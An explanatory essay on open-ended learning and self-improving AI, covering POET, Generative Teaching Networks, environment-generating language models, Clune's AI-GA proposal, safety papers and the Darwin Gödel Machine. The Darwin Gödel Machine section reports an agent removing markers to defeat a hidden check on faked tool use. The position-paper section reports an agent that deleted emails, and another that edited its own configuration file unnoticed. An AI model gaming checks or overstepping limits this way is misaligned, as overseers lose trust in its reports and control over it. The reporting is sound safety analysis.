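They called the result the most open-ended demonstration to date. The count supports the narrower claim that the richer encoding let the system keep producing new courses for longer. But it measures novelty against the system's own walkers, so a rising count doesn't show that people would find the new courses more interesting. The comparison also changed both the encoding and the algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

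### Generative Teaching Networks

POET can only rearrange terrain, but a neural network could in principle generate any kind of training material and learn which material teaches best. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) tried this with images.

Their system has two loops. In the inner loop, a generator *G* takes random noise **z** and a label **y**, such as "7", and outputs an image for that label. A new learner network with random weights trains on batches of these images for a few steps:

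$$v_t=\beta v_{t-1}+\nabla_{\theta}\,\ell_{\text{inner}}\big(\theta_t;\,G(\mathbf z_t,\mathbf y_t),\mathbf y_t\big),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha v_t$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> is the learner's weights after *t* steps, ℓ<sub>inner</sub> is its error on the generated images, and α is the learning rate. The running total *v*<sub>t</sub> starts at zero and combines the current gradient with earlier ones. The factor β, called momentum, lets earlier batches keep influencing the weights, but less with each step.

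In the outer loop, the trained learner takes a test on real images. Its error there depends on its final weights θ<sub>T</sub>, these depend on every batch it saw, and every batch depends on the generator's weights φ. The whole chain is differentiable, so backpropagation can run from the test error back through all *T* training steps to the generator. Such and colleagues describe this update in words. As plain gradient descent with a learning rate η, it is

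$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\,\nabla_{\phi}\,\ell_{\text{outer}}\big(\theta_T(\phi)\big)$$

The generator is thus trained only to produce images that make the learner better on real ones. Its training doesn't reward realism, unlike that of the generator in a generative adversarial network, which is trained to make images that are hard to distinguish from real ones. Each round uses a new learner with a randomly chosen architecture, so the data can't depend on the peculiarities of one network. Differentiating through a long training process is unstable, and the system became reliable only when the group normalised the weights of both networks.

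Fixing the order of the training batches also helped. The best version replaced the generator's random noise with a learned sequence of 32 batches of 128 inputs, always used in the same order. This worked better than shuffling the learned batches, and both worked better than using fresh noise each time. After a few dozen training steps, mostly on images that no person would recognise as digits, learners reached over 98% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Such and colleagues offer several possible explanations without settling on one, including that a single strange image may combine the information in many normal ones.

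Synthetic data has the advantage only in short training runs, and real data overtakes it with more steps. The group therefore chose a task for which short training is enough, *neural architecture search*, where a program tries out many network designs and needs a quick estimate of how good each would be after full training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, 128 training steps on synthetic data ranked the more promising half of the designs about as well as three full passes through the real data, and did so roughly nine times faster. The rank correlations with the usual, longer evaluation were 0.56 for synthetic data and 0.52 for real data. Over all designs, the correlation for synthetic data was 0.36.

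The group then scored 800 random designs this way and fully trained the best one. The table compares that design with those found by random searches that scored candidates in other ways. In weight sharing, the candidates reuse one set of weights. A graph hypernetwork is a separate network that predicts the candidates' weights.

| How the search scored designs | Final error on CIFAR-10 | Search cost, GPU-days |
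|---|---|---|
| Training on real data | 3.88% | 10 |
| Generative Teaching Network | 3.84% | 0.67 |
| Weight sharing | 3.92% | 0.25 |
| Graph hypernetwork | 4.3% | 0.42 |

The first three rows differ very little in error, and each search ran only once. Searching with generated data took much less compute than searching with real data, though weight sharing took even less.

Such and colleagues argued that a generator could encode every possible learning environment, including whole virtual worlds with their own physics, because some neural networks can in theory compute anything a computer can. That would supply the generated environments that form the third pillar of Clune's plan for general AI. Nearly all their experiments were on image classification. The exception was CartPole, a beginner's exercise in balancing a pole on a cart, but there too the generator produced labelled examples pairing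 situations with actions, rather than an environment to act in. A new learner could balance the pole after a single training step on these examples, though training the generator had taken as many simulator steps as training an ordinary agent. The paper is good evidence that a network can learn to produce useful training examples, but almost none that it can learn to create environments. The group acknowledged this gap between theory and practice.

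### From regret to environments written as code

Later researchers kept the idea of generated environments but replaced most of POET's parts, starting with the fixed score range for deciding whether a task is worth practising. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that in PAIRED (2020), one network builds levels for two agents, a protagonist and an antagonist. The builder's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gets nothing for an impossible level, which both agents fail, or for one that both find easy. The difference serves as an estimate of *regret*, which *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) defines as the gap between the agent's expected score on a level and the best possible one. ACCEL (2022) brought back mutation, making small edits to earlier levels and keeping the edited levels with high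 estimated regret.

Both methods aim to train one agent that can handle many levels, whereas POET had a specialist for each. With only one agent, there is no transfer step, and skills have to spread through the agent's shared weights. Researchers can then test the agent on levels it has never seen. But transfer was the part of POET that mattered most in its own experiments, and it offered an easy way to rescue an agent stuck in a crouch.

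Later systems used language models to invent tasks. In LLM-POET (2024), a language model writes the changes to the environment, replacing random mutation. In OMNI-EPIC, which Clune co-wrote the same year, a model writes the environment as program code, and a further check by a model filters out uninteresting tasks. Code can describe practically any task, so it offers the range that Such and colleagues had hoped to get from generators, without requiring differentiation through anything. In COvolve (2026), language models write both the environments and the policies, which are opponents in a game. The instructions for the environment writer include a mandatory check that the level is solvable.

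In work from 2025 and 2026, the learner is a language model. R-Zero (2025) trains one copy of a model to set questions and another to answer them. *R-Diverse* (2026) identifies a weakness of such loops, a "diversity illusion" in which the questions vary on the surface but keep exercising the same reasoning skills. POET's designers had faced a version of this problem, and they switched from comparing courses by their settings to comparing them by how the walkers ranked on each.

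Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, use a single model that alternates between writing environments in Python and learning to solve them. For each environment *e* it also writes a hint *h*, and the regret is

$$r_D(e)=\bar r_A(e\mid h)-\bar r_A(e)$$

that is, the average reward with the hint minus the average without it. The hint does the work of PAIRED's antagonist by showing that the task is possible. Regret makes up 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% depends on whether the solver wins between 40% and 60% of the time, which is close in spirit to POET's 50-to-300 rule. For a model with 30 billion parameters, this training raised the average over eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3, while the best fixed set of environments reached 53.0.

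The designer reads a new document from outside the loop, such as a page from a science textbook, before it writes each task, and this kept the tasks varied. Without these documents, it produced the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the model can't write environments more complex than it can express, so even a search space of all programs has a practical limit.

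Tencent's Fan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents*, question whether the task designer needs to monitor the learner at all. Their tasks are carried out on a computer through typed commands. A group of language-model agents changes each task over 15 generations by making it longer, altering the situation or requiring a rarer skill, and checks that a reference solution still works. The model in training affects only the pace, moving on to the next task in a lineage once it succeeds in more than six of eight attempts.

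The two models trained this way peaked at 71.5% and 64.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of such work, compared with 62.9% and 55.1% when trained on tasks built around their own failures. Fan and colleagues argue that a model's failures show only what it gets wrong in situations it already meets, and that they become rare as it improves. They implemented the failure-based method themselves and updated its tasks only every 50 training steps, so a version that updated them more often might do better. Their own method keeps POET's lineages of mutating tasks but drops the pairing that POET is named after.

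## Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms and its dangers

POET and Generative Teaching Networks each automate one part of an AI researcher's job. In May 2019, *AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) proposed automating nearly all of it. An *AI-generating algorithm*, or AI-GA, would start from something simple and learn to produce general AI, by which Clune roughly means AI at least as smart as people.

### The manual path and the Three Pillars

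Clune calls the usual approach the "manual path". Researchers look for the building blocks of intelligence, and a typical paper introduces or refines one of them, such as a new kind of memory or a better way to set a network's starting weights. He lists more than 50 candidates and says the list is far from complete. Someone then has to combine the right ones into a working machine, a step that researchers rarely mention. A component may work well with some parts but not with others, and a fault in a machine with a hundred learned parts would be hard to trace. The most ambitious combinations he knew of had joined about six to thirteen components. Clune thought that completing this path might take something like the Apollo program, while science mostly rewards small teams for publishing a few papers a year.

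An AI-GA would learn the building blocks instead. Clune divides the required research into Three Pillars: learning the network's architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the training environments.

Work on architectures was the furthest along. Search programs had already found network designs that beat the best human designs on standard image tests. Work on learning algorithms is usually called *meta-learning*, because an outer learning process improves how an inner one learns. In one version, the outer process looks for starting weights that let ordinary training learn a new task in a few steps. In another, it trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward over time. This network then learns new tasks with its weights fixed, through changes in its internal activity alone.

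Clune considered generating environments the hardest and least studied pillar. POET and Generative Teaching Networks were the group's early attempts at it. The main difficulty is deciding what to reward the generator for. Rewarding it for making agents more intelligent would require a measure of intelligence, and even with one, the score would be sparse and deceptive. Clune illustrates the problem with an example from Stanley and Lehman, who imagine breeding bacteria for their results on IQ tests.

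Clune preferred an open-ended search that keeps producing new environments, hoping that general AI would eventually appear as the solution to one of them. He tentatively suggested rewarding an environment when agents from earlier environments still have something to learn there and learn it faster than agents starting from scratch. He said he didn't have the answer.

### Evolution, computer vision and the cost of computing

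One of Clune's two main reasons for favouring AI-generating algorithms comes from the history of machine learning. Researchers first tried to program computer vision by hand. Then they designed features such as edge detectors and let a learning algorithm combine them. From about 2012, networks learned the features too, and performed better. Clune expected learning to replace hand design in machine learning systems themselves. The example supports him only partly, since people still designed the networks that learned those features.

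His other reason is that evolution has already produced human intelligence, so learning as much as possible is "the only approach that we are certain can work". But evolution used far more computation than any laboratory has.

Clune accepted this objection, conceding that the manual path uses computing power more efficiently and that nobody knew how much an AI-GA would need. He replied that computing power grows exponentially, and cited the AI researcher Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods that can use more computing power win in the long run. Clune also predicted that researchers would work out what environments contribute to evolution and could then reproduce it with a tiny fraction of the computing power. He gave no estimate to support that prediction, though his case depends heavily on it.

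Clune thought the AI-GA path was more likely to reach general AI first, though with "high uncertainty". He expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term. He argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of success would justify far more investment than the AI-GA path was getting.

### Large language models as a test

Large language models fit neither path neatly. As on the manual path, people designed their architecture and training method, and people wrote most of the text they first learned from. But nobody had to assemble dozens of separately built modules. One fairly simple design, trained at enormous scale to predict text, picked up many of the skills together, much as Sutton's observation would suggest. A language model can also learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, like the recurrent networks of the second pillar.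 The recent systems that generate their own training tasks come close to the third pillar.

Clune had foreseen this kind of outcome. He wrote that if a few basic principles turned out to be enough, the result would look more like an AI-GA than like manual engineering, and would vindicate the AI-GA approach. This makes his forecast hard to refute, because a success for the manual path counts against it only if that path needed many parts. A stricter test is what the algorithm learned for itself. The manual path has been ahead so far by that test, since *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which Clune co-wrote, still described most AI systems as bound by fixed architectures that people had designed.

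The balance may be shifting, because language models now do part of the engineering. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic said in May 2026 that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in a report commissioned by Anthropic that the company's benchmark scores had risen as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with coding. METR considered these figures substantially uncertain, and outsiders can't check them properly because Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence. If they are roughly right, general AI may come by a mixed route, in which engineers build a system largely by hand and the system then helps design its successors.

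### The dangers Clune saw

An AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) is meant to start a runaway process that ends in intelligence greater than our own, and Clune regarded this as the largest ethical concern specific to the approach. Experiments might achieve little for years because one ingredient is missing. Once someone adds it, the same computing power could suddenly be enough, and the scientist responsible might find out only afterwards. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress beforehand, but he considered a sudden jump possible. The group's own systems have shown nothing like it, and even Enhanced POET slowed down as it ran.

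He also worried about the values such a process would instil. Someone who builds an AI-GA sets up conditions and leaves the agents to develop within them. If the agents have to compete for survival, as animals do, the violent and deceitful ones may do best, even though nobody intended it. Fierce competition might also be the fastest way to make an AI-GA work, which would tempt some organisations to use it despite the danger.

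Clune was less sure how much opacity mattered. People who build a machine piece by piece learn something about what each piece does, whereas an AI-GA would produce a very large black box. But he thought the difference might not matter, because ordinary neural networks were already so hard to interpret.

Clune's last concern was that the agents themselves might suffer. He saw no good reason to believe that artificial agents could never feel anything, and thought that an exact simulation of a human brain and body probably would. Animals suffered enormously during the evolution of human intelligence, and an algorithm modelled on evolution might cause similar suffering in simulated agents. Clune asked whether society should ban such algorithms and look for ones that involve no suffering. He left the question open, and remarked that even raising these subjects was risky for his career.

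### His reasons for publishing

Clune believed that AI-GA research was more dangerous than the manual path, but he still urged more people to take it up. He argued that technology has done more good than harm, though he admitted that AI-GAs could be an exception. Earlier technologies had no aims of their own, so their record is weak evidence about a technology that might have them.

He also argued that society can prepare better if it knows about the path and its risks. This is a good reason to publish the warnings, but much of the essay tries to recruit researchers, which he didn't need to do to warn people. Clune tells researchers, for example, that they are less likely to be scooped because the field has few competitors.

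Clune's remaining argument was that if this is the fastest path to general AI, someone will take it. He struggled to think of a powerful technology that humanity didn't invent soon after becoming able to. Even if he is right, it matters when the technology arrives and how well prepared people are. By his own account, there was little work on generating environments and none on combining the pillars, so more researchers joining the work could bring general AI sooner and leave less time for the safety research he called essential. Clune acknowledged that "very intelligent people" had disagreed with his decision to publish.

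### What the designer wants and what the agents want

A year later, Clune returned to the subject with two Uber colleagues in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020). They distinguish three things that can differ from one another. The *ideal objective* is what the experimenter wants, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents come to pursue.

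In ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentive is nearly always a direct translation of the ideal objective. For example, a researcher who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is more of a guess about which conditions will eventually lead to something the researcher wants.

Ecoffet and his co-authors illustrate this with evolution. They suppose that its ideal objective was beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which has no obvious connection with that objective, and the agents it produced want something different from both. Hunger made our ancestors eat enough, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Sexual desire led people to have children, but birth control now lets them satisfy that desire without reproducing.

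Most work on AI safety treats such gaps as faults to fix. The usual illustration is a superintelligent machine told to make paperclips, which converts the whole planet into them because its objective sets no limit. The 2020 paper views the gap more favourably. Its authors argue that nearly everything of moral worth exists because people pursue things like love, justice and creativity instead of maximising their number of descendants. It may therefore be desirable for an AI to outgrow the incentives that produced it.

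But they judge the gap between what evolution rewarded and what humans value by human values, which came out of that same gap. A designer who had wanted only reproduction would consider humans a failure, and nothing guarantees that artificial agents would depart from their incentives in ways people like. The paper touches on this problem when it discusses moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. If moral realism is correct, capable agents might reason their way to the same morality as ours, but philosophers still dispute it.

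### Control, creativity and the forked run

Ecoffet and his co-authors compare two societies that are trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything, including better ways to make weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and what they may share, and progress suffers. Open-ended search involves the same tradeoff between freedom and control. It makes discoveries by exploring paths the designer wouldn't have thought of, so tighter control may rule out the paths that lead to them. The designer also influences the search only indirectly, as a regulator influences an economy, and a small change to the starting conditions can have large effects much later.

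Biology offers evidence on both sides. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when people released cane toads in Australia to solve a problem, the toads failed to solve it and did great ecological damage. Shaping an existing creature may be much easier than steering a whole ecosystem.

One experiment they proposed would measure how predictable an open-ended search is. Researchers would run the search for a fixed time, fork it into several copies, continue each copy with different random numbers, and see how far the copies diverge. The idea goes back to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who asked what would happen if the history of life were replayed and doubted that human-level intelligence would appear again. If the copies end up with similar agents, a trial run gives some indication of what later runs will produce. The more the copies diverge, the less researchers can infer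 from one harmless run about whether the next will be harmless.

A second proposal would use the Innovation Engine, which evolved pictures for many classes of object, to test control. The algorithm would have to find good pictures for wanted classes without ever finding a high-scoring one for a forbidden class. The paper reports no results from either test, and its authors said they could offer few confident recommendations.

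### Essential for superhuman AI, or too unpredictable to deploy

Four years later, a group at Google DeepMind argued that AI could not become superhuman without open-endedness. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, began with a definition of the kind the field had lacked. An observer watches a system produce one result after another and tries to predict the later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error in predicting result number *T* after seeing the first *t*. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

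$$\text{Novelty:}\quad \forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')]>\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnability:}\quad \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)]<\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Novelty means that later results will always include some that are harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the past results always makes later ones easier to predict. A television showing random static lacks novelty, because the observer soon knows everything there is to know about the static. A television that keeps jumping between unrelated channels lacks learnability. POET meets both conditions, but only until it levels off.

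They mainly argue that a superhuman AI has to do many things better than any human, which requires discoveries nobody has made yet. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't keep making such discoveries, because an observer who has learned the data will eventually find nothing new. They therefore expected that training ever larger models on such data would soon stop producing much improvement, and wanted models to experiment and learn from the results, as scientists do. This is a good argument for learning by experiment, but it is less convincing as proof that open-endedness is "essential", because the definition requires endless novelty, and an AI could surpass people at a very wide range of tasks without that.

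Hughes and colleagues accept the concerns of the 2020 paper but see less conflict between safety and progress. By their definition, what an open-ended system produces must be learnable for people, so the system stops being open-ended once people can no longer understand its output. Building such a system therefore requires keeping people informed. However, the definition gives builders no reason to switch the system off when people stop understanding it, and a discovery that people do understand, such as a recipe for a toxin, can still be dangerous.

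Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper first posted in 2025, adopt the same definition and reach a more worrying conclusion. Their subtitle is "Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents". Because a less predictable result always lies ahead, they argue, no safety test can cover everything the system will go on to do. They write the estimated risk of a future result *A* as

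$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

where *h*(*A*) is the harm it does and *M*<sub>t</sub> is what the observer has learned by time *t*. An early result may fall below the acceptable limit and a later one exceed it, so the testing has to continue for as long as the system runs.

Unpredictable results needn't be harmful, though. A program that endlessly invented surprising chess problems would be quite safe. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment. They also claim that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two always worsens the third, but they illustrate this rather than prove it.

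Their most concrete evidence comes from language-model agents that are not yet open-ended. One agent was supposed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software condensed it and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. Another agent added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These are ordinary engineering failures, but they show how a rule can get lost in a system that runs for a long time and modifies itself. The paper's suggested remedies include monitors that adapt along with the system and a limit on how much complexity can increase from one result to the next.

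Sheth and colleagues are unclear about how much they want to restrict. They first say that the risks must be dealt with "before further development". Later, answering the objection that caution could hold back valuable research, they say they don't want to constrain development broadly.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Clune's later work applies the archive of stepping stones to programs that rewrite themselves. One such program, the Darwin Gödel Machine, is named partly after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible to find, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

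Their system improves a coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that gives the model tools and organises its work. The first agent could only run commands and view or overwrite files. In each round, the system picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent looks at records of its attempts at programming tasks, proposes an improvement, and writes it into a copy of its code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

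After 80 rounds, the agents had gained more precise editing tools and had learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on two programming benchmarks.

| Benchmark and model | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, tasks used in the search, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| SWE-bench, same agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
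| SWE-bench, same agents with o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| Polyglot, 50 tasks used in the search, o3-mini | 14.0 | 38.0 |
| Polyglot, full benchmark, o3-mini | 14.2 | 30.7 |

The gains carried over to other language models, so the search hadn't merely found tricks that suited one of them. The two Polyglot rows show that the best agent did noticeably worse on the full benchmark than on the tasks used to select it. The 50% on SWE-bench may therefore be too high, since it comes only from selection tasks.

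Two comparisons support the design. When the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, so it helped that the agents doing the editing were improving too. When the system kept only the latest version, a single bad change held back every later version. The best SWE-bench agent descended from two versions that had scored below their parents, and a search that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

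The system automates much less than an AI-GA would. The language model never changes, people choose the tasks, and the rules for running the archive are fixed. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and the result still fell short of the best commercial agents of the time.

Zhang and colleagues ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, let the agents change only their own code, and kept a record of every modification. They found no malicious behaviour, but one agent cheated in a separate experiment, where the task was to stop the model from making up the output of tools it had never run. The software put markers around real tool use, and a hidden check looked for these markers in the model's own text, where they were a sign of faked tool use. The agent got a perfect score after two modifications by removing the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone.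 The model still made up tool output, but the check could no longer detect it. Cheating was more common when the agents could read the checking code. The researchers were able to find out what had happened from the record of changes, but this still required people to read it.

Others have extended the approach. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of an agent's whole line of descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents, a successor that can also edit its own procedure for modifying itself and has improved in several domains. That procedure was one of the parts people had kept fixed in the original system, and this was one of the system's limits.

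### Self-improvement as a business

Recursive, the company Clune co-founded, is trying to do this on a commercial scale. In its launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. Tim Rocktäschel, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper on open-endedness, is another co-founder.

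In July 2026 the company agreed to run its research system on Amazon's computers. The company's chief executive, Richard Socher, says in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* that the system can already outperform years of human optimisation and that this advantage will compound.

Clune's argument for taking part has changed little since 2019. In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, he writes that self-improving AI is going to be invented "one way or another" and that its benefits are more likely to outweigh the risks, so he would rather help it go well. As a founder, he can at least influence the safeguards at one company. But his company adds a competitor to the race, and he now has a financial interest in the conclusion.

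The pace of that race is less clearly inevitable than the invention itself. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in June, in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models begin building their successors. Critics don't think Anthropic is holding back, as the title of the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) shows. But both Anthropic and its critics treat the speed of development as something people can decide.
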